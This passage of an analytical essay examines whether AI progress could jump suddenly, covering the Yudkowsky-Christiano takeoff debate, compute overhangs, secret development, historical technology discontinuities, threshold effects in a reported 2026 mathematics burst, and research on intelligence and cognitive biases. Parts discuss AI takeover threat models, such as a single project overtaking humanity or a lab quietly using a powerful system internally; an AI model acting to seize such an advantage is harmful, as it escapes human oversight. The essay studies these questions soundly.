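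The usual reply is that the chips will already have been running an earlier AI system. Suppose a laboratory replaces 100,000 copies of one system with 100,000 copies of a better one. If each old copy did 80 per cent as much useful work as a new one, total output rises by only 25 per cent. If it did 1 per cent as much, output rises a hundredfold, but then the new algorithm was already a huge leap, and the chips only multiplied its effect. AI Impacts concludes that making many copies can amplify a jump but is unlikely to cause one.

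Yudkowsky describes another way to use up an overhang, in which a group gets exciting results from a design and then runs it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. This was easier to imagine when AI experiments were cheap. A rich company can pay for a training run a hundred times as large as one that costs $10 million, but scaling up a $1 billion run by the same factor would cost $100 billion. Christiano accepted in 2021 that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a year.

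The contributor to the discussion of Ngo's post argues that an overhang can also build up because people are slow to notice a breakthrough. The recent rush to use more computing power for reinforcement learning may be a mild example, but it led to a few years of faster growth rather than a leap to general intelligence.

A deliberate restriction could create a larger overhang. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day began to. AI systems and chips would have kept improving in the meantime, so researchers would get the benefit of years of progress at once. This is the most plausible way unused computing power could cause a jump, but it would also start the feedback loop.

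### Secret development

A company can improve its AI gradually in private and then surprise everyone else with the result. Outsiders miss part of the trend, since the estimated acceleration at Anthropic rose when METR included unreleased models.

The size of the surprise depends on how long the company waits to release its work and how fast it progresses in that time. If research runs at its usual pace, a company that releases nothing for six months can hide six months of progress. To produce the ten-year jump that AI Impacts calls substantial, it would have to work in secret at twenty times the usual pace for six months, or at twice the usual pace for five years.

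The longer a company withholds a valuable model, the more revenue it gives up, and rivals may release something similar in the meantime. Yudkowsky doubts that this competitive pressure will always force an early release. A prototype can be far ahead of anything its developers are ready to sell, and a company may prefer to use a powerful system for its own research.

A company could still surprise outsiders by keeping its progress secret, though its own researchers would see no jump. Secrecy alone would probably hide only months of progress, so a large surprise would also require very rapid progress inside the company, most likely from a feedback loop.

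### Do competitors leave large gains unclaimed?

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated these questions in a long series of blog posts. Hanson expected AI to speed up growth across the whole economy, with many firms building on one another's improvements. Yudkowsky thought a single project could find a few key improvements and leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky later described Hanson as arguing that no single AI would matter much compared with an economy of seven billion people. He replied that very few of those people work on AI, and that they think slowly and share ideas badly. He thought a moderately well-funded project might therefore buy as much effective brainpower as all of them bring to the problem.

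Christiano later argued Hanson's side without adopting Hanson's view of what the first human-level AIs would be like. His central claim is that it's usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying to make it and the worse version is nearly as valuable, someone will make the worse version first. An investor who could eventually build an AI capable of taking over the world could have spent half as much six months earlier on a less capable one that still made enormous profits. A company could therefore leap far ahead only if all its rivals overlooked an opportunity worth a fortune.

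Yudkowsky thinks such oversights are common. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with the world's total investment in transport, but they worked on a part of the problem that most people were neglecting. In the same way, companies could invest a trillion dollars in AI and still miss the crucial idea, even if it was close to what they were working on. He also argued that if people reliably acted on valuable opportunities, spare vaccine factories would have been ready before the Covid-19 pandemic began.

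They disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, for the same reason. Yudkowsky saw a break in the trend that gradualists had failed to expect. Christiano estimated that the leap was worth a few years of progress, and attributed it to a large laboratory entering a field previously occupied by small teams. He argued that nobody can produce a similar leap just by spending more in a field that already attracts huge investment.

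Who is right therefore depends on whether many well-funded developers are pursuing the same measurable goal. When they are, as in coding and mathematics now, an improvement large enough to cause a jump is unlikely to remain undiscovered for long. Christiano's argument is weaker where progress is hard to measure or most developers share a mistaken idea about which approach will work.

### How the predictions have fared

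The table lists some of the predictions that are now possible to check, at least roughly.

| Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Hanson:** the first human-level AIs will be uploaded human brains | Machine learning is far ahead of brain uploading |
| **Yudkowsky (2013):** a moderately well-funded project may be able to afford enough computing power to overtake humanity | The leading models come from companies with some of the largest computing budgets in the world |
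| **Christiano (2021):** poor coding assistants will improve step by step and greatly speed up coding before any takeoff | This has largely happened |
| **Christiano (2021):** investment in AI will rise rapidly | Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI |
| **Christiano (2021):** competitors will erode the large profit margins of the chip maker Nvidia | Nvidia instead became the world's most valuable company in 2024 |

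The failed prediction about Nvidia matters for Christiano's wider argument because both rely on rivals quickly closing a profitable gap. Nvidia kept its lead for years even though everyone could see the rewards.

Yudkowsky's clearest success was a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave AI less than an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded.

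Yudkowsky had given the event about twice the probability Christiano had. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much on such questions, but Christiano thought even that might be too big a change, because neither had studied the matter closely. Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, but by less if AI still couldn't solve the hardest problems.

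The medal came earlier than Christiano expected, but it wasn't a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the five solved problems were no harder than others AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder, and neither system solved it. Christiano had also warned that the bet would reveal little about progress in crowded fields, because few people had been working on AI for mathematical proofs.

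A better test is Christiano's claim that AI would double the pace of AI research before any runaway growth began. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure such a pace. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has already made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, so one company may be close to that doubling. Yudkowsky's view in 2021 allowed for such a stage but didn't predict it. He expected AI to become extremely dangerous soon after it crossed some threshold of generality, and nothing so far rules that out.

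Christiano's economic forecast looks less likely to hold. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in one, but it is still growing at roughly its usual pace. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, there may not be time for the four-year doubling to happen first. Yudkowsky predicted something close to this in 2021, arguing that regulation and slow adoption would keep AI from affecting output much until very late. AI could therefore improve continuously, as Christiano expects, without several years of rapid economic growth as a warning.

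## How often has technology jumped, and has AI?

The arguments for a jump in AI are mostly weak, but other technologies have jumped, and their history might show how likely AI is to do the same. Researchers at AI Impacts looked for inventions that might have caused abrupt progress, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each invention they chose something to measure, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical records of it. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas.

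They fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to each trend and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. They called a jump robust if, in their subjective judgement, the new record was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

Twenty of the 38 trends contained jumps of at least ten years, 88 in all. Most occurred in patchy or noisy records, and only 14 were robust and exceeded a century. Ten events produced those 14 jumps: an Egyptian pyramid, the *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German long-range gun, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a new type of superconductor.

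### Bombs, planes and missiles

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, although the evidence is weak, so whether an invention counts as a jump may depend on what is measured.

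The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 money. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the United States may have spent so much because it could see that a large jump was possible, rather than the spending having caused the jump. By about 1939, most physicists thought such weapons were plausible.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons often have in mind a pile of fissile material, which goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as it grows. This resembles a self-improvement loop becoming strong enough to sustain itself. The 7,000-year jump in explosive power is a different event, and it is no evidence about how likely such a loop is.

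The first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour. Crossing the Atlantic at that speed would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. But a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, which planes didn't reach until 1919. By then gradual improvements had made planes much faster, and the first crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts measured a jump of 351 years over the earlier trend in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean.

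Missiles had to cross a similar threshold. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can go far only if it starts out fast. To cross the Atlantic, it needs to reach about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of any plane in the 1950s. When the Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, the record jumped by about 500 years' worth of progress. Grace notes that people following the progress of rockets could have predicted this.

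### Does the base rate apply to AI?

Of the trends, 32 per cent had at least one robust jump of more than a century. This share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and that the sample is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a separate sample, in which 12 of 50 technologies seemed to involve a big discontinuity. If a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, as the paper supposes, the share is 8 per cent.

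It is also unclear which rate to apply to AI. The study suggests at least three:

- **Per year.** Each trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which implies a chance of about 1 per cent over ten years.
- **Per new record.** About 1.4 per cent of new data points were large, robust jumps. If AI sets a new record every month, that implies one or two such jumps in ten years.
- **Per unit of progress.** On average, 14 per cent of a trend's total progress came from large, robust jumps. If human-level AI is a point on such a trend, this is roughly the chance that a jump carries AI past it.

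The last figure is the most relevant to takeoff, but the selection of cases makes it an upper limit, and the true figure is probably much lower. Jumps were concentrated in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. General intelligence is closer to a product's overall performance than to one feature, so it should be less prone to jumps than the score on a single benchmark.

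Neither of the AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, which covered just two years. Two cases can't establish much, but they are the most relevant in the study.

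A jump may also signal faster progress to come. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. After the new superconductor appeared in 1987, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls this link a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, the faster progress after a jump in AI would matter more than the years of progress gained in the jump itself.

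### How a smooth gain can look like a jump

Many tasks have a threshold like the range of a plane. If the earlier 50-step project had 100 steps and still allowed no mistakes, an AI system that got each step right 95 per cent of the time would finish it on only 0.6 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent reliability it would finish on 37 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent it would finish on 90 per cent.

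The table shows what happens if the error rate halves every year.

| Year | Error rate per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 73% |

The error rate falls at a steady exponential rate, but the success rate barely changes in the first year and rises by over 7 percentage points in the second. At the first year's pace, the second year's gain would have taken more than 12 years. AI Impacts' method would count this as a jump of more than 11 years, though probably not a robust one, because two scores are too few to establish a trend. Real systems can sometimes detect and correct their mistakes, which makes the threshold less sharp.

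This effect was central to a dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that such abilities couldn't be predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that emergence was a "mirage" that appeared only when researchers used nonlinear or all-or-nothing scores. In the 100-step example, the ability seems to appear suddenly if you count finished tasks, but improves steadily if you count correct steps.

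Later work partly supports both sides. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that smoother scores remove some of the jumps but not all. When researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some runs learn an ability and others don't, with few in between. The average across many runs changes gradually, but a single model can still jump.

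*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task with a threshold that doesn't depend on the score. At a given level of difficulty, a transformer can't solve the task unless it has a minimum number of layers, so adding one layer can produce an ability that was completely absent. But this is a jump in one task. If different tasks need different numbers of layers, a developer who enlarges a model passes a few thresholds at a time, and the model's overall ability can still rise smoothly.

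### Did AI jump in mathematics?

Mathematics in 2026 is the best test so far. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark is a set of especially hard problems, written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent.

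In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the pseudonymous writer djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, with help from the company's internal models.

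Tier 4 doesn't show a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. Two earlier models had scored 83.0 and 90.2 per cent, so Astra solved only about three more problems than the better of them. A gain of that size takes about five weeks at the average pace since July 2025. The test could hardly have shown a substantial jump anyway, because scores stop at 100 per cent. Ten years of progress can arrive at once only if the earlier trend was below 10 points a year.

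Part of the rise may also come from corrections to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a perfect model could have scored at most 62 per cent on the original 50 problems.

The count of open problems looks more like a jump. Mathematicians had been resolving fewer than one of the top 100 a year, so resolving 32 is more than 30 years of progress at the old rate. That would be a substantial discontinuity, though not a large one. At the rate of the record year, 32 problems are only eight years of progress. The results also arrived over several months, so the trend may have become much steeper without any single leap.

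### Was it a threshold?

The count measures mathematics as a whole, and AI entered it much as planes entered the record for crossing the Atlantic. People have already solved the problems they found easy, so most of those that remain are at or beyond the limit of human ability. An AI system slightly below that limit would solve almost none of them, while one slightly above it might solve many. The count could therefore leap even if AI's ability rose smoothly.

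The months before the burst fit this explanation. AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In February 2026, they solved over half of the ten research questions in a challenge called First Proof, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes. OpenAI announced in May that an AI had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and Alpöge published a counterexample to another famous conjecture in July. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), AI had solved three of the 50 unsolved problems in one of Epoch's collections by the end of that month. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Progress was very fast, but each stage was a plausible step from the one before.

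Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after an intermediate result. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, have a real part of 1/2. In October, about six weeks before the complete proof, an OpenAI model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Experts had expected a single leap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the mathematician Frank Calegari as remarking that nobody had imagined proving the 7/8 bound without also proving the full hypothesis.

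The progress was also uneven across fields. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in the rate of publicly announced discoveries. It found that discovery had accelerated sharply for software vulnerabilities and "somewhat" for mathematical results, but it found no dramatic acceleration in optimisations. A sudden leap in general ability would probably have shown up in all three at once. The difference could arise because AI needs to reach a different level of ability in each field before it speeds up discovery, though companies may also have kept some discoveries private.

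A system close to a threshold can get the same score on a controlled test as one far from it. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, five AI systems attempted 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two and the other four solved none. One of those four may have been much closer to success than the others, but their scores are the same.

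### Was it money?

Greater spending could also produce a burst of results, either because developers spend more on each problem or because they try many more problems. The evidence is mostly against higher spending per problem. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result in the October release cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so even at $1,000 per problem the project would have cost about $4 million, a small sum for a company of its size. The result about the zeta function was an exception and probably took much more computing power.

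Costs have also fallen as scores have risen. In October, First Proof (2026) published results from its third set of ten problems. OpenAI's model solved seven, two more than in the previous round, and its total cost fell from $117 to $36. An academic team's system built on the same model solved nine, also two more than before, and its cost fell from $3,200 to $1,888. Each round used different problems, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but higher spending per problem can't explain these gains.

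Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples. A computer can sometimes find counterexamples by checking many cases, so one might also expect them to make up most of the results if developers had simply paid for longer searches. djbinder found a similar share of counterexamples, about a fifth, among AI results on the top 300 problems, and a quarter among human results over the past decade.

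The number of attempts probably mattered more. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two earlier models could also prove one of Astra's results, the existence of a long-sought kind of algebraic object, after people pointed them at the problem. Perhaps the earlier models hadn't proved it first only because nobody had tried them on it. It may also have helped that whoever chose the problem for them already knew AI could solve it.

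None of these figures includes the cost of training. If the models behind the burst had unusually large training budgets, spending could explain part of their ability even though they are cheap to use. The best way to tell the explanations apart would be to give older and newer models the same problems and the same budget, as Adamczewski and Bloom do, and also score partial progress. In a real jump, one model would be far ahead of its predecessor on both complete and partial solutions. In a threshold effect, partial scores would rise steadily while complete solutions rose suddenly. Comparing models with similar training budgets would then show how much of the gain came from spending.

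On present evidence, the most likely explanation for the burst is that AI's mathematical ability improved steeply but continuously until it crossed a threshold, and that companies made the burst larger by suddenly trying thousands of problems. The case for a sudden jump in the ability itself is much weaker.

### Why a smooth trend can still be a surprise

People who had watched the earlier steps were still astonished. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), from Proofs and Prompts, collected mathematicians' responses to the October release. In it, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought the zeta function result was "complete science fiction". Epoch had warned that some Tier 4 problems might resist AI for decades, but AI systems solved them all within 14 months.

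The success rate on a whole task can be a poor early warning. In the 100-step example, a company that checks only whether its AI can finish the task sees a success rate of 0.6 per cent after one year and might reasonably ignore it. Two years later the rate is 28 per cent. If the company had measured errors at each step, it could have predicted the rise from the beginning, and it would not have taken the sudden rise as proof that AI had begun to improve faster.

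However, measuring the trend well is not enough to predict when AI will reach a particular capability. Rocket engineers could calculate how fast a missile had to go to cross the Atlantic, but nobody knows how reliable an AI system must be to run a research project or a company by itself. AI could therefore improve steadily and still reach that level of reliability years before its developers expected.

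## Do more intelligent people reason with fewer biases?

Arguments for a takeoff in machine intelligence often assume that a more intelligent machine would also have better judgement. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption in people by giving them both an intelligence test and a set of problems that tend to produce biases, which are errors in a predictable direction. More intelligent people do better overall, but their advantage varies greatly from one bias to another. It is close to zero for the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports one's own side.

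### Capacity, disposition and learned tools

The psychologist Keith Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia", modelled on "dyslexia", for irrational thinking and behaviour in people of adequate intelligence. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, he gives two causes of it.

The first is that people are "cognitive misers", who tend to use the least demanding way of thinking available. Stanovich illustrates this with a puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is single. Nobody knows whether Anne is married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

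The answer is yes, though more than 80 per cent of people say there is no way to tell. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Most people can work this out when told to consider both possibilities, but they lack the disposition to do so unprompted. Stanovich reports that highly intelligent people are only slightly more likely to have this disposition. Intelligence tests mostly do not measure it, because test-takers already know they have to think hard.

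The second cause is a gap in what Stanovich calls "mindware", a term he takes from the cognitive scientist David Perkins. Mindware covers learned tools such as probability, logic and the principles of a fair experiment. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

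Among 1,000 people, the test will correctly identify the one who is ill and wrongly identify about 50 healthy people as ill. The chance that someone who tests positive is ill is therefore 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. The most common answer is 95 per cent. An intelligent person who has never learned to take account of how rare the disease is can easily make this mistake.

Psychologists measure how closely intelligence and rationality go together using correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Stanovich puts the correlation between IQ and avoiding miserly thinking at 0.20 to 0.30, and between IQ and having the right mindware at 0.25 to 0.35. These correlations are modest, and much of the later debate is about whether his estimates are too low.

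### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The best-known measure of miserly thinking is a three-question test that Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball.

The ball costs 5 cents. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so 2x + 1 = 1.10 and x is 0.05. Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

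The arithmetic is easy, which suggests that most mistakes come from not checking the first answer. Frederick also found, in support of this, that people did much better on a similar problem about a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, with the banana costing 13 cents more. That problem needs the same algebra, but a wrong answer comes to mind less readily. People who answered 10 cents to the original question also thought it was easier than those who solved it did. They guessed that 92 per cent of people would get it right, while those who solved it guessed 62 per cent.

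Frederick collected results from 3,428 people, most of them students, in 35 studies. Only 17 per cent answered all three questions correctly, and 33 per cent got none right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had the highest average, fewer than half had a perfect score. Scores correlated at 0.44 with the SAT, an American university entrance test, and at 0.43 with the Wonderlic, a short test of general ability that some employers use.

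The test also predicted some choices about money. Frederick offered people a hypothetical choice between $500 for certain and a 15 per cent chance of $1 million, which is worth $150,000 on average. Of those with perfect scores, 60 per cent took the gamble, compared with 31 per cent of those who scored zero. But people with perfect scores were also more willing to take some gambles worth less on average than the certain amount, so they weren't simply better at calculating expected values.

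Psychologists disagree about how much the Cognitive Reflection Test measures reflection and how much it measures ordinary ability. Toplak, West and Stanovich report in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* that scores predict performance on other bias problems even after accounting for cognitive ability. But Sinayev and Peters (2015) point out in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* that the questions also require skill with numbers, which could explain part of the link.

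Scores on a longer, seven-question version of the test are even more closely related to intelligence. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between these scores and scores on an intelligence test. In tasks that paid people for good choices, those with higher reflection scores also made more choices that agreed with a standard rule for combining uncertain evidence. Reflection therefore seems to go with rational choice, but it is far from independent of intelligence.

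### Which biases track ability?

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, tested university students for a much wider range of biases. In seven studies, many of the most famous biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. In a further experiment, more able students tended to avoid some other biases. The table gives examples of both kinds.

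| Bias | Example | Did more able students avoid it more? |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction effect | Thinking that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller | No |
| Framing effect | Preferring a treatment with 90 per cent survival to one with 10 per cent mortality | No |
| Anchoring | Giving a higher estimate after seeing an irrelevant high number | No |
| Sunk-cost effect | Sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive | No |
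| Outcome bias | Calling a sensible decision bad because it turned out badly | No |
| Denominator neglect | Preferring 9 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Guessing "red" for 70 per cent of cards when 70 per cent are red | Yes |
| Belief bias | Rejecting a valid argument because its conclusion is false | Yes |

Probability matching shows how much these errors can reduce accuracy. If 70 per cent of the cards are red and the rest are black, someone who always guesses "red" will be right 70 per cent of the time, while someone who guesses "red" for 70 per cent of the cards and "black" for the rest, without knowing which is which, will be right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

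The design of the experiments explains much of the difference between the two kinds of biases. To test for a framing effect, researchers can give one group a survival rate and another group the equivalent death rate. Each person sees only one description, so nobody can notice that the two groups are answering the same question. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, say that framing, anchoring and several other biases are largely independent of intelligence in such experiments.

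If everyone sees both descriptions, more intelligent people can use their advantage, because they can see that the researcher is testing whether their answers are consistent. The same happens in tests of belief bias when the instructions tell people to judge only whether the conclusion follows, not whether it is true. To avoid a bias, people have to know the relevant rule, notice that it applies, and hold back their first response long enough to work out a better one. Intelligence helps most with the last step, but it doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed the problem.

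Suppose 90 per cent of a more able group and 50 per cent of a less able group can overcome a bias once they notice it. If the task makes the bias obvious to everyone, the groups differ by 40 percentage points. If only a tenth of each group notices it, 9 per cent of the more able and 5 per cent of the less able avoid it, a difference of 4 points. Everyday decisions are usually more like the second case, since a patient who hears a survival rate rarely hears the death rate straight afterwards.

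These studies could have missed a small advantage for the more able students, for two reasons. University students are more alike in ability than the general population, which tends to weaken correlations. And when each person sees only one version of a problem, researchers can't calculate how biased any individual is. They have to compare the size of the bias between more and less able groups, and doing that precisely takes a large sample.

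### Are the measures too unreliable?

A more general objection is that single bias problems are poor measurements. If someone's score depends heavily on luck or a momentary lapse of attention, it can't correlate closely with anything. Psychologists describe this with a measure's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that doesn't come from random error. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

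Suppose the true correlation between rationality and intelligence is 0.54, and the reliability is 0.46 for a bias task and 0.86 for an intelligence test. Researchers would then observe the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is about 0.63. The observed correlation would be only 0.34. That is within the range Stanovich reported, so his modest figures are compatible with a much closer underlying relationship.

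Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, addressed this problem by combining several tests. They gave 331 people aged 18 to 35 ten tests of cognitive ability and four tests of rationality. The rationality tests had reliabilities of 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.72 to 0.91 for the ability tests. They then used a statistical model to estimate what the tests in each group had in common, leaving out each test's random error. In this model, the correlation between rationality and general intelligence was 0.54.

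This is about twice the figure for many single tasks, but a model in which rationality and intelligence were the same thing fitted the data significantly worse. The rationality tests also remained correlated with each other after the researchers accounted for intelligence.

The combined measure covered rationality unevenly. It explained 74 per cent of the variation in a test of the conjunction effect, but only 11 per cent in a card puzzle about testing a rule. The researchers also had to leave out one of the four tests because people who did better on everything else did worse on it. That test used problems like the one about the rare disease, and the score was the distance from the correct answer.

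One possible explanation is the scoring. In one of these problems, the correct answer was 67 per cent and the typical mistake was 99.5 per cent. A person who made the typical mistake was 32.5 percentage points out, while someone who had no idea and guessed 50 per cent was 17 points out. More intelligent people may have scored worse because they made the typical mistake more often instead of guessing.

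Burgoyne and colleagues found other evidence that the distinction between capacity and disposition is less clear than Stanovich's theory suggests. People's ability to control their attention, for example by looking away from a flashing symbol, explained much of the link between rationality and reasoning ability. Holding back a first response therefore seems to be a skill as well as a habit. They also cite a study in which measures of people's thinking habits explained only another 3 per cent of the variation in rationality after researchers accounted for SAT scores.

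The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which Stanovich, West and Toplak published in 2016, is the most ambitious attempt to measure rationality directly. It has 20 subtests. When they were developing it, Stanovich and West divided rationality into habits of thought, such as resisting easy answers, and knowledge, such as an understanding of probability. They also counted beliefs that get in the way, such as astrology. Burgoyne and colleagues put the correlation with cognitive ability at around 0.50 for two of the subtests, which cover probabilistic and statistical reasoning. So a longer and more careful test gives a figure close to theirs, at least for this type of reasoning.

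Some researchers doubt that rationality is separate from intelligence. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes research by the psychologist Timothy Bates, who tested both abilities in a large sample of twins. Bates concluded that rationality tests are in effect another way to measure general intelligence. In *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, Erceg, Galić and Bubić found only a weak common factor behind several bias tasks. Most of that factor was explained by skill with numbers and "actively open-minded thinking", a willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs.

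By contrast, *Cognitive Style Shaped by Framing* (2026) reports that thinking style predicted rational thinking better than intelligence did, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.36. But the study had only 72 students, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The objection about reliability is strong when studies found a weak correlation between intelligence and performance on a single task. It suggests that intelligence and skill in reasoning about probability are much more closely related than early studies implied. But if there is truly no correlation between intelligence and a bias, better measurement can't create one. And a high correlation between intelligence and overall rationality doesn't show that every bias weakens as intelligence rises.

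### Judging evidence from one's own side

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence by whether it favours one's own view. Stanovich and West asked a group of Americans whether the United States should ban a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other vehicles. About 78 per cent said it should. The researchers asked another group whether Germany should ban an equally dangerous American car, and only 51 per cent said it should.

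More intelligent participants were just as biased as the rest. Stanovich and West found the same pattern when they compared students' beliefs with their habits and politics. Smokers, for example, were less likely to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. Fifteen beliefs showed such a bias, and in none of them was it smaller among the more able students.

This fits the explanation about noticing, because people who see only the question about the German car have no reason to wonder what they would think about an American one. An intelligent person can also find more arguments for an opinion, so intelligence could even make the bias worse.

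In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested that possibility with 1,111 Americans. They first measured participants' numeracy, or skill at reasoning with numbers. Each participant then saw a table of results from an invented study, either about a skin cream or about whether banning people from carrying concealed handguns reduced crime.

The tables were easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of the same kind:

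| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants in such experiments usually see only the first two columns of numbers. Many notice that crime rose in far more cities with gun control than without it, and conclude that gun control increases crime. But the table also includes more cities with gun control. The percentages show that crime rose in a smaller share of them, so the data favour gun control.

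Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so the correct answer sometimes supported the liberal view and sometimes the conservative one. In the skin cream problem, people of both parties did better the more numerate they were. In the gun problem, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's politics. People whose side the data supported were more likely to answer correctly than those whose side the data contradicted, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 points among the highly numerate.

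Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people accepted the obvious reading of the data when they liked it and did the harder calculation when they didn't. They argued that this could be rational, because one person's opinion about guns has almost no effect on crime, while disagreeing with friends and family can hurt that person. This defence works only if the goal is to fit in, since the belief still doesn't match the evidence.

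The result became famous, but the estimate was imprecise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been as small as 4.

### What happened in the replications

The largest test so far found no such effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand repeated the experiment with a representative sample of 2,355 Americans in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). They used the same numbers in the tables but covered five topics: guns, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

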